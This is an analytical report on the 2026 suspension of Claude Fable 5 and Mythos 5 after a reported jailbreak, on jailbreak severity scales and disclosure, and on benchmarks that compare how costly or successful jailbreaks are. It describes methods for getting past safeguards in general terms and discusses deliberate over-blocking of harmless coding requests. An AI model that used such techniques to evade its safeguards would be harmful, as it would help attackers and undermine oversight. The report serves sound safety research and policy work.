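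Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to verify users' identities.

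Accounts of what led to the order differ. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the government had received one potential jailbreak. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and had not explained the security concern in the order. The administration said publicly that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

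Some early news reports described a much broader failure. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive*, citing Axios, said officials were worried about a jailbreak that allegedly defeated the classifiers for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Anthropic disputed that any reported jailbreak had led to a harmful result, and its later account of the Amazon report concerns only software.

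Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. Earlier testing supports this, since the UK institute had found a way past the safeguards of every model it had tried by the end of 2025. But a narrow jailbreak could matter more on a model with exceptional hacking skills than on a weaker one, which the argument leaves out. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

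### What the Amazon researchers obtained

On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

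If these tests are accurate, the outputs in the report gave criminals almost nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence that the technique itself was harmless, because the Amazon researchers may have tried it only on easy flaws. A better test would use the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in the report.

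Anthropic also calls what the technique unlocked routine defensive work. That description is hard to reconcile with the list of uses Anthropic published after the model's return, which includes writing exploits among the activities Fable 5 should block. At least one output therefore seems to fall into a category that Anthropic itself wants blocked, even though a much weaker model could have produced it.

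The government published little that would settle the matter. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is public only in Anthropic's words, but if CAISI held that view of the original safeguards, it would be awkward for the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not say there how serious the jailbreak had been.

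On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic changed one safeguard before the model came back. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

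The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how the new classifier would handle an attack aimed at it. Even the old technique might get through after many attempts, though Anthropic says that anything the model reveals in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker. FAR.AI also found that Fable 5's safeguards held when it tested them the following month, as described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

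The new classifier wrongly flags harmless requests more often, especially in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, although its January paper on classifiers had reported refusal rates on real traffic.

Fable 5 was already blocking many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic calls these blocked requests its "safety margin". Such a margin is more necessary in cybersecurity than in most subjects because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic divides that work into four categories.

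| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block, until Anthropic can limit such work to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
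| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Finding vulnerabilities falls into one of two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities. A request to check a program for flaws may look identical in both cases, so the request often won't give a classifier enough information to choose the right category.

The margin lowers the score at which the classifier blocks a request. Suppose a classifier scores requests for apparent danger from 0 to 100, and those that would really help an attacker score 60 or more. The developer sets the limit at 30 instead of 60. If a jailbreak disguises requests and lowers their scores by 20 points, a dangerous request that would have scored 70 scores 50, and the classifier still blocks it. With the limit at 60, it would have got through. A request that would have scored 45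 now gets through, but it was harmless. However, the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60. Redwood Research had made a similar trade with the strict threshold of its injury classifier.

Anthropic uses this picture to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin or, sometimes, requests whose purpose is ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

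A margin protects well against disguises that lower the classifier's score a little, but research on adversarial examples shows that a search can move an input far into the region the classifier labels safe. The UK institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking is one such search. A wider margin may make the search longer, which fits Anthropic's stated aim of making serious jailbreaks expensive, but it does not rule them out.

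### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common standard. Developers could not agree on which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had no agreed point at which to intervene. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
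|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
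| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The first axis, capability gain, concerns hacking skill and depends on whether the output helps an expert or only a novice. The third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill with language models and measures how hard it is to get that output once the attacker knows the technique. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the working answers from many bad ones still needs the expertise the model was supposed to supply.

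The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, which is CJS-4, and of getting a model to reproduce a simple database attack from common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

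Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has no quick fix, because it becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or because a single output is severe enough, such as one revealing a new critical flaw in widely used software. The last reason partly addresses a worry about applying the concept of universal jailbreaks to cybersecurity, where one successful request may be enough. The rule also prevents a developer from arguing for a lower level after the calculation, although the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes used to calculate it.

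A drawback of adding the scores is that a technique's secrecy can offset its danger. A technique known only to one expert team may give that team abilities that no other tool offers, yet get the same total as a public trick of modest use. If a second team finds the technique, or the first one leaks it, the total rises even though the model has not changed. The draft leaves it to assessors to decide whether to correct for this by raising the level.

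Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in logging software used by many Java programs, which became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool or model can. The attacker gains something that nothing else provides, so the capability score is high and the other three scores count too. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be graded CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

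By contrast, an image classifier's true robust accuracy depends only on the model and the threat model. The base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for ordinary software flaws, also describes the flaw itself and stays the same over time. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since a criminal gains nothing from a jailbroken model if an ordinary scanner can do the same task.

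The CJS score is less suitable for judging safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak protection, jailbreaks of the better-protected model may fall to CJS-0 because attackers have an easier alternative. The score would then correctly reflect the added harm, but it would not show whether the safeguards work.

The same rule also settles the argument over the Amazon report in Anthropic's favour. If weaker models could produce everything in the report, as Anthropic found, the capability gain was zero and the starting level is CJS-0. That may well be right, but Anthropic proposed the rule after the dispute, ran the comparison itself and had an interest in getting its model back on the market.

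### Other scales

CNAS had published a different scale on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It too has four axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique, and "depth", which is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although an attacker who can direct an agent for hours can do far more than one who gets a single answer.

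The bigger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. The government would then choose a response to match the severity, from requiring a repair to cutting off public access. Under this process, officials could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before 12 June instead of leaving Anthropic to do it afterwards.

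Security specialists had been building similar scales for their own use. 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of flaws in AI models, uses a scoring system modelled on CVSS to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* drew lessons from two decades of such scoring and argued that Anthropic's proposal mattered more for the political dispute around it than for its technical detail.

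In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS and reports that it grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, its members already exchange collections of jailbreaks, which makes the Forum a suitable place to develop a common scale. A shared score could help members decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, although the companies would be writing the standard that grades their own products.

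### Reporting a jailbreak

A severity scale is of little use if developers never hear about the jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere safe to report it. Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release.

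Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, but neither lets a researcher explain how a technique works. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks, which supports their view, at least for narrow techniques.

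OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into their programmes and sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. One technique often works on several models, but it is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

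The company then grades the submission by criteria that the researcher cannot see. It has a reason to be strict, since acknowledging a universal jailbreak contradicts a claim that outside testers found none. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers are also reluctant to acknowledge reports for fear that a written record of a known danger could later help somebody sue them. They offer little direct evidence that this explains why any particular report went unacknowledged.

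Anyone who broke an image classifier's defence could publish the attack, because a misread photograph was unlikely to harm anyone. A working jailbreak for weapons instructions, however, is dangerous to publish before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but want a time limit on the secrecy. In ordinary computer security, the person who finds a flaw usually stays silent for a few months while the company fixes it, but may tell others who are affected during that time.

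Anthropic's new programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks, launched when Fable 5 returned, comes close to this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. But the programme does not pay, and it covers only attacks on Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure, since Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons remains closed although the danger there is at least as great. They also cite Anthropic's earlier warning that without well-paid legitimate channels, some people may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

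For now they ask developers to accept reports year-round, publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term they want a clearinghouse outside the companies, which would check and grade each jailbreak, alert every affected developer and the government at once, and later publish figures on how long repairs took. The clearinghouse would follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, although developers do not have to respond to them. Developers would no longer control the grades under a clearinghouse, but it would have to protect a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model.

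### Testing commitments after the suspension

When the export controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help run tests. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and it will work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this work was already under way, since Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and an executive order of 2 June had called for closer cooperation.

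Earlier access alone would probably not have prevented the dispute, because government red teamers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The promise to report jailbreaks quickly addresses the problem more directly, because in June officials learned of a technique from a third party and acted before the two sides had agreed on what it could do. Anthropic still has to decide which jailbreaks are significant enough to report, so the promise's value depends on the same judgement of severity.

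Anthropic said that the rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all leading developers. In September, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, describes it as modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Such a body could grade jailbreaks in place of the developer concerned, though the grading would stay within the industry.

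## Comparing safeguards across developers: attack rates, attack costs and required tests

A severity scale grades a jailbreak after someone has found it, but customers and regulators also want to know in advance whose safeguards are hardest to break. System cards rarely show this, because each developer chooses its own tests and mostly compares a new model with its own earlier ones. Several outside organisations now each apply the same tests to many companies' models, but their measures differ, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

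### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for the leading models of four companies. They collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by one experienced red teamer. The attacker's goal was to get the models to answer 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

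To save money, the team first ran each combination on eight requests per field. It tested combinations that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and ran those that again worked on at least half on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. Anthropic's first bounty had been stricter, requiring answers to all ten of its questions.

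| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the red teamer's 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost of finding a first one, by field | $102–$206 (none in biology) | $307–$581 (none in biology) | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

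The average in the third row is the team's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so the 63 for Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 altogether. But an attacker needs only one, and ten working combinations may be ten versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of a first jailbreak:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works × correction for near-copies.

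Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in 16 works, which is roughly the rate for Grok 4.5. The attacker tests each combination on 8 requests and, if at least half succeed, continues to a total of 103, the number the team calculated would reliably confirm a universal jailbreak. If one combination in ten goes on to the full 103, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, and the search costs 0.05 × 17.5 × 16 = $14. If the working combinations overlap so much that they contain only half as many separate ideas, the estimate doubles to $28.

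No combination worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the team had no success rate to put into the formula and used a standard statistical bound instead. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, and that an attacker drawing from the same pool would need more than 300 tries on average. Timm and colleagues put the cost at $14,200 or more. They give the same figure for both models in every field, and for biology on the two weaker models, so readers can't use it to tell which is best protected.

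### What the price leaves out

The $14,200 is a lower limit only for someone who searches in this way. All 67 techniques are static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live target, such as the UK institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models. An attacker with a new technique might spend far less than $14,200, but the leaderboard doesn't test this.

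The attacker's skill also matters a lot. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the red teamer's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An experienced attacker would usually need only one or two tries. The dollar figures cover the price of using the model but not the attacker's time, the cost of building tools like FAR.AI's, or the risk that the company notices and closes the account. This makes them hard to compare with the hours that the UK institute's experts needed.

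*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates its result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked in a single field, and none did so in biology. The red teamer found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, which suggests that its developer had concentrated on biology.

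The automatic judge may have contributed to that zero. On 600 human-labelled replies, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and in biology it missed a third. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The improvement may still be real, because the judge probably misses clear successes less often than borderline ones, and it detected the ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues say that the judge's errors do not affect the comparison between models, but for missed jailbreaks they could check this only on Grok and Gemini, because the labelled replies from Claude and GPT models contained no successful attacks.

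### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI had tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro two months earlier. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it refused every harmful request they made directly, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. The quickest took about 15 minutes and reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model remained nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding.

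The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add filters. But DeepSeek has also released the model's parameters, and it cannot fix the copies that people have downloaded. When FAR.AI built the leaderboard, it used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful requests and to produce sample answers for the judge's scoring guides.

Davies reported in 2025 that downloadable models were about 15 times easier to compromise than models that companies keep on their own servers. If a downloadable model can do a dangerous task well enough, strong safeguards on Claude or GPT do little to stop people from using AI for that task. Those safeguards matter most for tasks that only the leading models can do, which is why Anthropic's severity scale compares a jailbroken model with the available alternatives.

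### Success per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single attack attempt succeeds. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models, and its attacks include single messages and longer conversations. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the success rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, tested the same week, had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%.

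As in Bayoumi and colleagues' test, the risk from a persistent attacker depends on whether attempts are independent. Three explanations of the same 1.4% give very different results after 100 attempts at one request:

| How the successes are distributed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1.4% chance | 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76% |
| One request in ten is vulnerable, with a 14% chance per attempt | About 10% |
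| The same 1.4% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do | 1.4%, if the attacker keeps repeating one prompt |

The last case may be the most dangerous, although it looks the safest, because anyone who learns one of the successful prompts can use it every time. The risk therefore depends on how quickly people find and share those prompts. In the first case, nobody has a reliable jailbreak, but an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. A developer could distinguish these cases by repeating each attack many times and publishing the success rate for each request as well as the average.

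The average also depends on who is attacking. Gray Swan takes many of its attacks from public competitions, and 4,508 people entered the one it held in November 2026. They sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% got past a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each, so the overall rate combines skilled attackers with many people who never succeeded. It also counts every message as an attempt. Someone who needs ten messages to jailbreak a model therefore has one success in ten attempts, even if the jailbreak works every time. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. These figures are useful for ranking models that faced the same attackers, but they do not show how likely an expert is to succeed.

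Attacking models through conversations instead of single messages can change their ranking as well as their attack success rates. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models both ways. In conversations, GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.10% to 73.35%, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. The rate rose or fell by more than 15 points for eight of the models. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that interest doesn't easily explain why rates moved in both directions.

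Results also depend on whether testers attack the model alone or the complete product. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, while Astra refused 91.5%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for hacking on GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible because OpenAI presents its figures as evidence of better model training, whereas FAR.AI's attacks also had to get past the classifiers around the model. The two teams also used different attacks and counted success differently.

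### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much work it takes to jailbreak a model, just as security engineers often describe the strength of a lock or a cipher by the work needed to break it. If a test allows ten attempts, a model that gives a harmful reply on the first attempt and one that does so only on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100%. The paper instead counts the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, including those of any model that writes or judges the attacks, and plots the success rate against the total.

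They summarised each curve by the average computation used per request when half the requests had yielded a harmful reply. On a version of the open model Tülu 3 without safety training, every attack succeeded on every request within ten steps, so comparing success rates at that point would have shown no difference. But reaching the halfway point took 59 trillion operations with GCG, the gradient search, and only 9 trillion with a set of ready-made templates.

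The method also showed that later training made the model easier to attack. The templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of instruction training. Two further stages, meant to improve the model in other ways, raised this to 67% and then 90%, while the computation needed to reach the halfway point fell from 52 to 26 trillion operations. A developer who tested safety only after the first stage would have missed the decline.

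However, a model that takes more computation to attack is not always more resistant. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the largest of three Qwen2.5 models as against the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and takes correspondingly more computation to run, so much of the increase would have occurred even if it were no harder to fool. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of improved resistance. The templates' success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

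The attacks took little computation in absolute terms. A gradient search on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics card, or roughly one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not design attacks for particular defences. Computation is also a poor measure of human attackers' effort, because they mainly spend time. It is most useful for comparing automated attacks on the same model or on same-sized versions of it.

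### Safety scores that include harmless requests

The FAR.AI leaderboard uses only harmful requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would rank first. When FAR.AI made its requests directly, with no jailbreak, classifiers in Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model could answer. That was the right result, but Anthropic had acknowledged that the same classifiers also block a good deal of ordinary work, which the leaderboard does not measure.

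Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines five sets of tests, one of which uses common jailbreaking techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

When a score combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, the weights can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 95%. The second model scores higher (88 to 86) if refusals count twice as much as harmless answers, but the first scores higher (91 to 87) if they count four times as much. The combined score also makes it easy to overlook that the second model gives 15 times as many harmful replies. A hospital choosing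 an assistant and a government worried about weapons would reasonably want different weights, so reporting both percentages is more informative than reporting their average.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their companies' services but runs downloadable models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker would leave the classifiers out, but a downloadable model's low score may not apply to a company that runs the model behind good filters. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and its designers plan to add more sophisticated attacks later.

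The balance can shift after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts written by specialists, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A developer can change its classifiers at any time, so a figure in a system card may no longer apply to the current product.

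*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, proposes measuring a model's safety score on ordinary prompts and again after applying a standard set of jailbreaks, with the same judge both times. MLCommons calls the difference the "resilience gap". In the first trial version, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. Five models that also accept images lost 25.27 points on average.

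The gap shows how much a test without attackers can overstate safety, but it is a poor way to rank models. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has twice the gap of one that falls from 60% to 50%, yet it is safer both before and after the attack. The benchmark also uses the same prepared attacks on every model, so it doesn't test attacks adapted to a particular model's defenses. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, with more attacks and a more accurate judge.

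### A common standard for biological misuse

RobustBench could apply one test to image classifiers because researchers had agreed on a perturbation bound. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* instead makes seven recommendations about what developers should report. Developers would publish results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk and the share of harmless prompts that their safeguards wrongly block. They would also report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how capable the model remains when they do. These reports would combine information that existing comparisons mostly give separately.

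GovAI, a research organisation, also wants a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model. Vetted scientists may have a version with fewer restrictions, and another firm may sell the same model with different filters, so a single score can be wrong for many of the model's users. The requirements should become stricter as models get better at biology, and developers should reassess their safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. If a company relaxes its restrictions for vetted researchers, it should monitor their use more closely.

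OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows why testing several versions helps. SecureBio had about two and a half weeks before launch to examine it with different safeguards switched on and off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the outer classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, while versions with all their safeguards refused every time. Testing only the complete product would therefore have missed the fault, and the product would have depended on one layer of safeguards instead of the two OpenAI had intended. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every request on the same test.

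GovAI acknowledges that current tests provide little information about monitoring, account checks and other protections outside the model. It outlines a framework that would assess all of these and combine the results into "safeguard levels", each meant to be adequate against a particular kind of attacker. This is attractive because a company would have to make its threat model explicit by specifying whether its safeguards should stop a curious novice or a well-funded group. The framework is still a sketch, and a single level could hide a weak layer, as an average does.

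### What laws and agreements require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples. The article does not specify any attack that these measures must withstand. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

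Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which are closer to those compared here. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document "adversarial testing" to find and reduce serious risks. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The article is better read as requiring more than replaying a fixed collection of jailbreaks, because researchers have known since at least 2018 that such tests overestimate robustness, and a method with a known flaw is hard to call state of the art. A developer could still argue that replaying them is enough, because the article does not define adversarial testing.

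A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It comes closer to requiring adaptive attacks, since safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. It also requires outside evaluators in many cases, unless a company cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what the evaluators must receive, including adequate time and computing power, and access that may extend to the model's gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with these resources could run a white-box attack designed for the model, but the code doesn't require one or specify how much effort is enough.

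American rules have been less stable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies, most of them before any law required it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked independent audits. They also sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, without which even a very demanding attack cannot show that a model has failed.

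In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. An audit of internal controls may only establish that a company ran the tests it had promised. The announced terms don't require anyone to design a new attack against the safeguards, so the January standards would have to add that requirement.
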